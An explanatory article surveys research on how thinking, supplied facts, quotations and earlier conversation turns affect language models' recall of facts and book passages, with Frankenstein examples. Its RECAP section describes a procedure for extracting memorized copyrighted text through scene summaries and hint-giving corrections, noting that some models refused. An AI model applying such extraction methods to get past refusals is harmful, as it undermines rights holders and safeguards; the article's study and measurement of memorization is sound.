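In one case, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, the model gave 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, planned a search it could not run, and correctly gave 2018. Filler of similar length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not. The wrong answer was only a year off, so luck could explain a single case like this.

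The rest of the benefit seems to come from factual priming, where stating related facts makes the wanted fact easier to produce. The researchers take the idea from a theory of human memory, in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve. To test it, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed facts that repeated the question or stated either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. Then they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the remaining facts, with thinking switched off.

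The list improved pass@k considerably more than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain from thinking. When the researchers inserted it in place of the model's thinking, the result on EntityQuestions matched full thinking with far less text. Their filter let through facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and these facts might have acted as hints. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the list helped less but still clearly beat filler.

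For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers extracted the list, removed the tenth king, and asked again with thinking off. Given the first nine names, the model answered Birendra. Given filler instead, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

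This resembles the example of the tenth decimal of π. The bare question requires the model to go straight to a numbered place, but after the list it only has to name whoever comes next. The nine names also rule out nine wrong answers, including the one the model gave after filler. Most facts don't belong to a numbered series, so a list probably helps less with a typical question about a minor character or a date.

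It is unclear how much the facts help when a user wants only one answer. With ordinary thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 27.9 percent of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, averaged over slightly smaller sets of questions. With filler, it was right 26.2 and 55.4 percent of the time. Extra computation alone seems to provide most of the gain on a single attempt, and the content of the thinking makes more difference over many attempts. A user who asks for a list of facts gets some benefit from both the computation and the content.

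### The cost of a false fact

Errors in the facts a model writes down first can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search on, check every fact in each piece of thinking. They excluded thinking with no facts the checker could judge and sorted the rest by whether all the facts were true. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

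These gaps exaggerate the harm done by false facts, because a hard question tends to produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. Suppose a model attempts an easy question 100 times and a hard one 100 times. It states only true facts in 90 of the easy attempts and 10 of the hard ones. It answers the easy question correctly 80 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time, whether or not the facts it stated were true. Across both questions, the attempts with only true facts are right 73 percent of the time and the others 17 percent, although the false facts did no harm.

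The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They kept questions with at least ten attempts after true facts and ten after false ones, and left out those that the model always or never got right. They plotted each question's success rate after false facts against its rate after true ones and fitted a line, which should have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passed through zero, a 50 percent success rate after true facts would correspond to 42 percent after false ones.

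This supports the view that false facts do some harm, but much less than the raw gap suggests. Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because a success rate based on ten attempts can easily be off by 15 points, and such errors flatten a fitted line even where the two groups don't differ. The comparison also doesn't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. If the model starts with the wrong person of the same name, that mistake produces both. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence of causation, since they chose the irrelevant passages themselves and accuracy fell, though their model was tiny by current standards.

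The researchers reviewed only 20 of the checker's judgements by hand. All 20 were right, but the checker's error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. The checker also had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it may have counted some true but obscure facts as false.

Thinking can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers to TriviaQA with thinking off and on. For Qwen3-8B, thinking changed 11.7 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5 percent from right to wrong. For the 32B version, the figures were 10.2 and 6.3 percent. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but the harmful ones often followed remarks such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". A user who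 builds up context should therefore save the model's answer to the bare question and not assume that the later one is better.

### Choosing the attempts whose facts are true

If false facts lead to wrong answers, one remedy is to keep only the attempts whose facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how this would affect accuracy, using the 100 attempts they already had. On SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only attempts that stated some facts raised accuracy from 27.9 to 30.2 percent. Keeping only those whose facts were all found to be true raised it to 31.3 percent, which still left the model wrong on more than two-thirds of the questions. On EntityQuestions, the easier set, accuracy rose from 56.9 to 58.4 and then to 59.8 percent.

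The last step needs an outside check. The researchers' checker could search the web, but the model answering from memory could not. A user with a search engine might as well look up the answer directly. The method makes more sense when the surrounding facts are easy to check and the wanted detail is not, for example when the user has a reliable summary of a novel but no copy of the text.

Asking the model to check its own facts is a weaker substitute. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts. The models could judge whether a statement was true before they could produce the fact themselves, so checking in a separate session might catch some errors. But after further training with a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked and accepted both the old and the new one as correct. If training text contains two versions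 of a detail, say from a novel and its film adaptation, a model might approve either.

### Whether models do this well unprompted

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether models already make the best use of thinking when they recall facts. They added "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that think by default. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 61.2 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 90.8 to 91.5 percent for GPT-5.2. The average gain across the four models and two sets of questions was 0.8 percentage points. Switching thinking off lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average in the three open models.

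Ma and Hewitt conclude that models don't reason about facts as well as they can by default, and contrast this with mathematics, where the cue didn't help. The contrast holds for the three open models, but GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, gained 1.2 points in mathematics, more than it gained on TriviaQA. The cue may have prompted it to put more effort into both kinds of task. The cue alone probably won't help much.

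Training made a larger difference. The researchers let GPT-OSS-20B think about TriviaQA questions and rewarded it for right answers, without judging the thinking. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent, and on Natural Questions from 30.7 to 34.9 percent. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, it rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, which could be chance.

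The training doesn't seem to have taught the model to prime itself with better facts. Its thinking on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in it. For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then chose "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling" and stopped.

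Yang and colleagues got similar gains without any written thinking. They trained three open models to answer questions directly, rewarding correct answers, and made sure that the test questions shared no facts with the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30 to 46 percent. The models again did not really improve on SimpleQA, where they were hardly ever right to begin with. This kind of training seems mainly to turn answers that a model gives occasionally into its usual ones.

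Training that rewards only the final answer can also reinforce errors. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way. GPT-4.1-mini judged that between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' thinking contained a false statement. When a model reached the right answer despite such a statement, the reward strengthened both. In later multiple-choice tests, the rate at which models picked these false statements rose by about 5 points, compared with close to zero for false statements that had received no reward.

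Whether the model retracted the statement before answering made almost no difference. These tests measured recognition, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller. Still, a model that corrects itself while thinking may be more likely to make the same mistake after training.

### How many facts to ask for, and when to check them

None of these experiments varied the number of facts a user asks for. The short lists that Gekhman and colleagues extracted worked nearly as well as the full thinking, and each extra fact adds another chance of error. If each fact has a 90 percent chance of being true and errors are independent, a list of five is entirely true 59 percent of the time and a list of ten 35 percent. Asking for about five facts seems a sensible start, unless the detail belongs to a sequence, in which case it is better to ask for the sequence from its beginning.

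The facts should be close to the wanted detail and easy to check. A user who wants the name of the first inn that Ishmael passes in New Bedford might ask for five facts about his walk through the town that evening, and tell the model not to name the inn yet. It might reply that he arrives on a Saturday in December, has missed the boat to Nantucket, carries his things in a carpet-bag, walks with Queequeg, and passes the Sword-Fish Inn. Only the fourth is false. Ishmael doesn't meet Queequeg until later that night, at the Spouter-Inn, and an account that puts them together in the street could easily lead the model back to that inn.

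The user should check the model's facts before asking the final question, because a false fact in the conversation can affect later answers, and even a correction leaves the original statement in the context. It is safer to copy only the facts that check out into a fresh session and ask the question there, leaving out any line that already gives an answer.

She should then ask the question in several fresh sessions with the same list. If the answers differ, taking the most common one helps, but it can still be wrong. On about a fifth of the TriviaQA questions that *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* analyses, UL2 gave the right answer in at least one of 20 attempts but gave another answer more often. Agreement is a better sign, though a model can make the same mistake every time.

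If a second list of checked facts doesn't produce a steady answer, a third probably won't either, and the model may not have the detail at all. At that point, or once the new facts are no easier to check than the detail itself, she needs to stop and look in a copy of the book.

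## Giving the model titles, summaries, opening lines and corrections

A user can also supply the context herself by naming the book, the chapter and the people before she asks for the detail. She can check these facts beforehand instead of relying on the model's memory for them. But whatever she supplies may help the model guess, so she needs to keep a record of what she has told it.

### A session on *Frankenstein*

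In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature hides beside a cottage and learns to speak and read from the family who live there. One night, in a nearby wood, he finds "a leathern portmanteau containing several articles of dress and some books". The books are *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and the *Sorrows of Werter* (Shelley's spelling of Goethe's *Werther*). The novel is out of copyright, so anyone can check the passage online, in chapter 15 of the 1831 edition or volume two, chapter seven, of the 1818 first edition.

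A user who wants to test whether a chatbot can recall this passage needs a question with only one right answer. "What does the creature find in the wood?" is ambiguous, because some chapters earlier he also finds a fire that beggars have left burning in a forest. If the chatbot answered "a fire" at first and "a portmanteau" after some discussion of the cottage, the context might only have clarified which find the user meant. A better question is "In *Frankenstein*, what does the creature find on the ground one night while he is living beside the cottage?"

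She asks this in a fresh session, with search off, and saves the answer. In a second session, she builds up to the same question in steps and notes what information she gives the model at each step.

| Step | What she asks | What she has supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Who tells the story in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in the 1831 edition? | Title, author and edition |
| Part | What happens to the creature in the chapters he narrates himself? | That he narrates some chapters |
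| Scene | Where does he live while he is learning to speak, and what does he do at night? | That he learns to speak, and that his nights matter |
| People | Who are the people he watches, and how do they spend their days? | That he watches several people |
| Detail | The original question, word for word | That he lives beside a cottage and finds something on the ground one night |

The first four steps don't mention a wood, a bag or a book. If the chatbot brings up any of these itself, she counts it as recall and notes the turn.

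She should check the chatbot's replies as she goes, because even a true one can lead to a later error. At the fourth step, the reply might correctly include the detail that Felix, the son of the family, teaches a visitor named Safie from Volney's *Ruins of Empires*. This adds another book title to the context, and the chatbot may later wrongly place that book in the portmanteau.

It helps to mark the portmanteau, the clothes and each of the three titles separately in the final answer. If the chatbot says only "a bag with some books in it", she can ask which books without giving anything away, since it has already mentioned them. Some parts are also easier to guess than others. A model that knew only that the first edition's title page quotes *Paradise Lost* might well guess Milton. The clothes are harder to guess, and there is less reason for study guides to mention them.

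### Asking "which three books"

Many people would ask, "Which three books does the creature find in the portmanteau?" The question gives the model the fact that there is a portmanteau with three books in it, so the model only has to recall their titles.

The number also changes the mistakes a model is likely to make. If asked what the creature found, a model that remembers only Milton and Plutarch might stop at two. If asked for three books, it will probably add a third title, and *Ruins of Empires* is an obvious candidate, which would make an incomplete answer false. A model inclined to list all four has to drop one, and may happen to drop *Ruins of Empires*, which would make its answer correct.

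She should start with the most open question and add details only if it fails. "What was in the portmanteau?" mentions the bag, "Were there any books in it?" suggests that it held books, and "Which three?" adds the number. She credits the model only with details her questions haven't already supplied. A correct answer to the last question shows that the model could produce the titles, but not whether it knew there were three.

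### Longer quotations

She can also quote the text itself. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, published in October 2026 by Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, measures how much a longer quotation helps. The researchers took about 50,000 extracts from a public collection of web pages often used for training. They gave three open models, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B, the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each extract and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 32 tokens of the original. They counted an extract as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million. This threshold is so low that someone who tried a borderline extract once would almost never see the original wording.

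Llama produced extractable continuations for 116 extracts when given 32 tokens, 384 when given 64 and 659 when given 128. For Falcon, the numbers were 44, 285 and 571. Giving the models four times as much text raised the count about 6-fold for Llama and 13-fold for Falcon. Even so, the highest count was only 1.3 percent of the extracts, which the researchers had picked at random. The rate should be higher for famous novels, because many web pages copy or quote them.

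*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the usual explanation for this effect. A longer prefix narrows the range of likely continuations, which can raise the probability of a memorized one enough for it to count as extractable. According to the paper, a longer prefix should reveal more only if there is more memorized text to find.

That expectation seems too generous, because a longer prefix can also make a continuation easier to work out. In one of Satvaty and colleagues' examples, the prefix contains website error messages for lines 600 and 602 of a file, and the continuation is the message for line 604. In another, a forum post repeats itself, so the model can copy the continuation from the prefix. Their examples appear to start at the top of each page. If so, a longer prefix moved the target further down the page, and the three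 prefix lengths weren't tested on quite the same text.

The researchers also tested the effect of putting other text before the prefix. They searched a collection of encyclopaedia articles, medical texts and online questions for the documents closest to and furthest from each prefix. Putting the closest document first lowered Llama's count from 116 to 95 with 32-token prefixes, but raised it slightly, from 659 to 672, with 128-token prefixes. The results were also more stable with the longer prefix. Of the extracts that passed either with or without the closest document, 72 percent passed both ways at 32 tokens and 91 percent at 128. Most of the extracts that changed were borderline.

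The paper concludes that added text suppresses more continuations than it brings out. The totals support this for two of the three models at 32 tokens, but at 128 tokens the totals differ by only a percent or two in either direction. The added text was also a poor match for what a user would supply. For example, the document selected as closest to a government bulletin on personal income in September 2009 was about oil taxes in Alaska.

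Occasionally the added text made a large difference. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" alone, Llama assigned the next 32 tokens a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. With added text that included a question about words for a lover of silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700. The ode's second line mentions silence, which may be part of the reason. The researchers chose this example because the change was so large, so it doesn't show how much added text usually helps.

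The effect of position is harder to assess, because the prefix always came immediately before the continuation in the main experiment. In a chat, hidden markers separate the user's message from the reply. When the researchers added such markers, the three models' measured memorization fell substantially at every prefix length, much more than it had changed when they added documents. This suggests that a quotation works best directly before the text it is meant to elicit. A chatbot user can't remove the markers, but she can end her message with the quotation and ask the model to begin its reply by repeating it.

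### Mentioning the subject indirectly

Added prose can also make a fact harder to recall. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with questions based on a short story. A direct question might ask for a country's official language. In the story version, someone with an invented name travels to that country on business and has to fill in government forms. The model must say which official language this person should use.

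The researchers tested nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,742 facts of nine kinds in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The story versions generally lowered accuracy in all five languages. Accuracy fell most on questions about capitals, native languages and company headquarters. It hardly changed on questions about continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. In English and Chinese, the story improved answers about who manufactured a product. The larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones, but size made less difference in the Qwen family.

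Part of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted only if the model's output began with the expected words, and a model asked about a traveller might start with the traveller's name instead. The researchers gave each model three sample answers to copy, which should have limited this problem. The models could also write only ten tokens, which left no room to think before answering.

These stories contain the subject's name but no useful facts about it. The model has to connect the traveller to the country before it can answer, and the business trip doesn't help it recall the official language. The facts that Gekhman and colleagues supplied, such as the names of the first nine kings of Nepal, were much more closely related to the answer. It therefore makes sense to name the subject again in the final question of a staged session. "What does the creature find?" is safer than "What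 does he find?" after several turns about Felix and his father.

### Summaries and first sentences together

In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of context on a much larger scale. They tried to make models reproduce passages from 35 books and 20 well-known research papers. The books were 15 public-domain classics, including *Frankenstein*, 15 bestsellers still in copyright, and 5 novels too recent to be in the models' training data.

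A language model first divided each chapter into scenes, which averaged about 500 tokens in the classics. For each scene, it listed the characters, summarised the events in order without quoting, and copied the first sentence. The researchers then gave the model under test these three items and the chapter title, and asked it to write the original passage, beginning with the first sentence. Because they supplied all four items together, the results don't show how much any one of them helps by itself.

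The main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its most common form,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n),

where L is the number of words in that sequence, m the number of words in the original and n the number in the model's version. Take the original words "I found on the ground a leathern portmanteau" and the version "I discovered on the ground an old leathern trunk". They share "I", "on", "the", "ground" and "leathern" in that order, so L is 5. The texts have 8 and 9 words, which gives a score of 10/17, or 0.59.

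This example shows that a paraphrase can get quite a high ROUGE-L score. Even unrelated English passages share enough common words to score above zero, so a score means little until it is compared with what a model could get without having seen the text.

The table gives the average scores on the public-domain classics for four of the models. "Scene details" means the chapter title, characters, summary and first sentence. The full procedure adds corrections from another model.

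| Model | Prefix | Scene details | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.164 | 0.632 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.275 | 0.534 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.152 | 0.258 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.237 |

DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, improved most when it received the scene details in place of a prefix. Some of this gain may not come from memory. A summary, unlike a prefix, shows roughly where the passage should end, and ROUGE-L falls if the output is much too long or too short. The supplied first sentence may also count towards the score, though it is only a small part of a 500-token passage.

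GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model, received the same kind of scene details but scored only 0.173, so the details themselves don't contain most of the wording. A larger model also imitates nineteenth-century prose better, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.173 and DeepSeek-V3's 0.632. DeepSeek-V3 had probably memorized a good deal of these books.

The research papers were harder. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.176 on them with a prefix, 0.362 with the details and 0.447 with the full procedure. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how much models from late 2026 can recall.

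### Corrections from a model that can see the original

In the full procedure, a second model, usually GPT-4.1, compared each attempt with the original and listed invented events, missing elements and inaccuracies. The first model then tried again. The second model was instructed not to quote the original or reveal the right wording, numbers or content. It could flag a wrong time, for example, but not give the correct one. The process continued for up to five rounds, ending sooner if the ROUGE-L score stopped improving noticeably.

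The researchers found that nearly half of the passages on which DeepSeek-V3 first scored below 0.95 did not improve with corrections. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round, and fewer than a fifth of the passages gained from any later round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made a measurable gain in the second round. One round of corrections is therefore usually enough.

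Some models refused some requests, which confounds comparisons between methods, so the corrections may account for only part of DeepSeek-V3's rise from 0.632 to 0.760. Scores also tend to rise when someone tries a passage several times and keeps the attempt closest to the original, even if the corrections are useless. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of attempts without corrections.

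### Whether the summaries and corrections leak the answer

The summaries leak some of the wording. In the paper's example, from the opening of *A Christmas Carol*, the summary describes the narrator joking about the simile "dead as door-nail". The instructions forbade quotations, but the summary still contains the best-known phrase in the passage. A model that had partly memorized the line would complete it much more easily with that phrase supplied.

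The corrections can also leak content. In an example from *Around the World in Eighty Days*, they named topics that the first attempt had left out, which revealed what the missing sentences were about, though not their exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 did better with corrections from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 Mini than with those from GPT-4.1 Nano. Duarte and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger models gave longer and more effective feedback, but longer feedback also has more room for hints.

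To measure the problem, they used GPT-5-mini to check the summaries and corrections for the first Harry Potter book. It flagged 6.2 percent of the summaries and 4.0 percent of the corrections as detailed enough to help a model with only a general knowledge of the book reproduce the wording. Claude 3.7 had reproduced about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from this book, allowing for small differences. The researchers note that discarding a tenth of these passages would still leave more than 2,500. That is a reasonable answer for exact wording, although it relies on GPT-5-mini to decide which summaries and corrections are too detailed.

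The check can test whether a model recalls wording but not plot, because the summaries state the plot. A model given a list of events can write a scene containing them without remembering any of them. To test recall of events, a user has to leave them out of her prompts.

Corrections are even riskier when the answer is a single fact. Suppose a model has no memory of the third book in the portmanteau but can think of five plausible titles, one of them correct. A single guess is right 20 percent of the time. If the user says "wrong" after each failed guess and the model never repeats one, it will reach the right title by the fifth attempt, even though the user has only told it that its guesses were wrong. Even one correction doubles its chance to 40 percent. It would be far harder for the model to guess its way through a 500-token passage.

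If the model names Milton, Plutarch and Volney, and the user replies that one of the three is wrong, she also tells it that the other two are right. If she says that Volney is wrong, she also rules out the most likely mistake. She should therefore save the answer the model gave before the first correction and score it separately from any later answers.

### The five control books

Duarte and colleagues used the five recent novels to test whether their procedure could produce a match without any memory of the text. The novels were *Atmosphere*, *Deep End*, *My Friends*, *My Name is Emilia del Valle* and *Say You'll Remember Me*, all published in 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. They provided 868 scenes in total, and the models received the same kinds of summaries, first sentences and corrections as for the other books.

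For any one book and model, the procedure recovered at most one matching 40-token passage, although the five novels contain roughly 10,000 passages of that length. Claude 3.7's 3,000 passages from Harry Potter are therefore very unlikely to come from hints and good guessing alone. The control also makes it unlikely that many of the matches came from models copying the first sentences.

The control is less informative about ROUGE-L. A 40-token match requires nearly exact wording, so corrections could make an attempt more like the original without producing a match. The control books' ROUGE-L scores before and after the corrections would show how high a model can get from the supplied material alone, but the main table covers only the classics and the bestsellers. Elsewhere the paper reports no clear improvement on the control passages, and a chart described in The Decoder's *New RECAP tool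 exposes just how much copyrighted text LLM's can regurgitate* shows *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit* and Harry Potter clearly above the control average. Both suggest that the high scores depend mostly on memory, but neither shows how much of its 0.760 DeepSeek-V3 could have reached without any memory of the text.

The control books also differ from the classics in how much writing about them is in a model's training data. That data probably includes essays and study guides about *Frankenstein* and quotations from it, but nothing similar for a novel published after training ended. A hint such as "dead as door-nail" may be very useful to a model trained on quotations of the line, even if it is useless to a model trained on nothing from or about the book. Tests on the five novels therefore can't rule out an effect from hints combined with partial memory. A closer test would use a book whose reviews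 and summaries were in the training data but whose text was not, though it would be hard to establish that the text was absent.

The researchers also tried five little-known books, and the models reproduced far fewer passages from these than from the popular classics. The models may never have trained on these books, or may have seen them too rarely to memorize much. A low score fits either explanation, and Duarte and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that a book was absent from the training data.

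## How earlier turns in a conversation lead to false recall

The context that helps a model recall a passage can also carry an error forward. Suppose a user discussing *Frankenstein* with a chatbot asks what Felix says when he discovers that the creature has taken the portmanteau. The chatbot invents an angry speech, although Felix never discovers this in the novel. It also wrongly lists Volney's *Ruins of Empires* among the books in the bag, and a few turns later it explains how finding that book in the wood changed the creature. Finally, the user asks for the name of Safie's mother, and the chatbot makes one up, since Shelley never names her.

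Felix's speech comes from a false premise in the user's question. If she asks in a fresh session whether Felix ever learns about the portmanteau, the speech should disappear. The story about Volney comes from the chatbot's own earlier mistake, so it should become rarer in a session where the chatbot hasn't yet listed the books. But nothing false came before the mother's name. The chatbot can say a lot about Safie and answers where it should abstain, and it may well do the same when she asks the bare question in a fresh session.

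### Questions that assume something false

Models often answer a question without checking its premises. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of test questions, includes "If the sun rises at sunset, do doctors recommend wearing sunglasses?" Some models answered the ordinary part of such questions and ignored the impossible condition. A false premise about a novel is harder to notice because it is usually plausible, and the user may believe it.

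Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, measured how far models follow a false text. They gave six models 20 sentences about a Wikipedia topic and asked them to write about the topic. In another version, they swapped the names of people and places so that all 20 sentences were false. With the false sentences, the share of the answer that came from the supplied text fell in every model, but usually only slightly. It fell from 72 to 69 percent for GPT-4o and from 50 to 46 percent for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 76 to 65 percent. The prompt began "With this information", which encouraged the models to rely on the text, and the test covered only 20 topics.

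When half of the sentences were true, all six models relied more on the text if the true half came first. The researchers' score counts true and false sentences alike, so it doesn't show which half the models relied on. They may still be right to conclude that models make better use of early facts than of late corrections.

### When context beats memory

A false premise competes with what a model has stored in its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this conflict by giving 31 open models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families and had at most 32 billion parameters.

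With the false statement, the models gave the memorized capital only 30 percent of the time on average. Most of them had memorized the capitals, since models with 1.4 billion parameters or more were right at least 85 percent of the time without the false statement. With it, the models gave the memorized answer 58 percent of the time for official languages, but only 7 percent of the time for companies' founders and headquarters.

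Larger models answered from memory more often. For book authors, this is partly because GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models had stored none of the authors, so they could not recall the right name instead of the false one. In 17 of the 31 models, reliance on memory was also higher for countries that appear more often in ordinary text, but this made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Later training had no consistent effect. Training Ministral 3 to follow instructions raised its reliance on memory by 21 points, while the equivalent step for Qwen3 lowered it by 13.

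In one variation, the researchers replaced the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models then favoured the false answer more, by a median of 19 points. This variation is close to what happens in a staged session, where a chatbot that describes a wrong scene in detail adds a similar passage to its own context.

The phrasing of the question had an even larger effect, changing the rate of memorized answers by up to 80 points according to the paper's abstract, or 95 according to its results. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, but their questions did not follow any false statements. Users therefore have more reason to try another wording when the earlier conversation may contain an error than when they ask a question on its own.

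Changing the subject after a false statement is an unreliable remedy because it reduces false answers in some models and increases them in others. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, the same kind of filler lowered it by 28 or even 39 percentage points.

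### Building on an earlier mistake

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors through three-turn conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A second language model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation, based on what had been said so far. The model under test was instructed to cite a source beside each factual claim.

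A judge based on GPT-5-mini then picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read them in full where it could. It checked whether each source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and marked each reply as a whole. To save money, the researchers limited the judging in each of the other three subjects to 100 conversations and up to five claims per reply.

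The table shows the average hallucination rate across the four subjects. The last column, which covers only research questions, shows the share of wrong references from the first turn that reappeared in a later turn. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Without search | With search | Wrong references repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 53.8 | 38.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 58.8 | not tested | 20.5 |
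| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, thinking on | 64.8 | not tested | 9.4 |
| GPT-5, thinking off | 71.8 | not tested | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 75.8 | not tested | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 76.8 | not tested | 3.7 |

These rates are high partly because the test counts a true statement with the wrong year in its citation as a hallucination, and because many of the questions concern obscure papers. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97 percent of references but only 88 percent of decisions about content. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

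In the three subjects that required citations, the rate rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, and give the repeated references as evidence. That would produce repetition, but so could other causes. If a model's weights link a topic to a wrong reference, the model may produce that reference whenever the topic comes up, even without the earlier turn. A model that had read the conversation also wrote the follow-up questions, which may have steered the conversation back to the same paper.

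A repeated reference also doesn't show that the first mistake caused any new ones. Between 80 and 96 percent of the wrong references were never repeated, and the later questions may have been harder. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, which the researchers attribute to narrower questions. To separate these causes, one would have to ask the same follow-up questions with the model's earlier replies removed.

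Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this for a different set of tasks. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, instructions in pieces over several turns. They then replayed the user's messages exactly but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, the average final score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264, it rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. So the content of the replies lowered scores regardless of their length, but the average effect was small.

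Some earlier replies also did more harm than others. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than a single complete instruction and removed one reply at a time. In 64 percent of them, at least one of these removals improved the result. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since each conversation offered about six chances to improve and most individual removals changed nothing. They tested tasks such as coding, arithmetic and database queries, so the effect on recalling a book could be larger or smaller. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly reports that shortening or dropping a model's past replies often didn't reduce the quality of its answers. In a staged session, though, those replies may contain facts that help the model recall the detail, so removing all of them could make it harder to recall.

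Errors can also accumulate within a single answer, as they can within the thinking that precedes it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that claims were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Some parts of a topic are harder than others, which would also make errors cluster. Chakrabarti limited this problem by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but that can't remove it entirely.

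On one set of long answers, the estimated error rate of Qwen3-32B rose from 11 percent at the start to roughly 28 percent at the end, an increase of about 150 percent. The smallest model's error rate rose from 63 percent to about 72 percent. The large model deteriorated faster but was still far more accurate at the end. The paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable, which is true only in the sense that their error rates rise more relative to where they started.

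Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly, and a high value is a warning sign of a false claim. For false claims that directly followed other false claims, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower than for the first false claim in a run. Agreement between answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct when they all follow the same mistake, which is another reason to repeat a question in fresh sessions.

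### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation for cases like Safie's mother, based on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. When they gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. Declining seems to be its default, since features that lead it to reply that it lacks information are active for any question. A question about Michael Jordan also activates features that represent a known name. These suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball".

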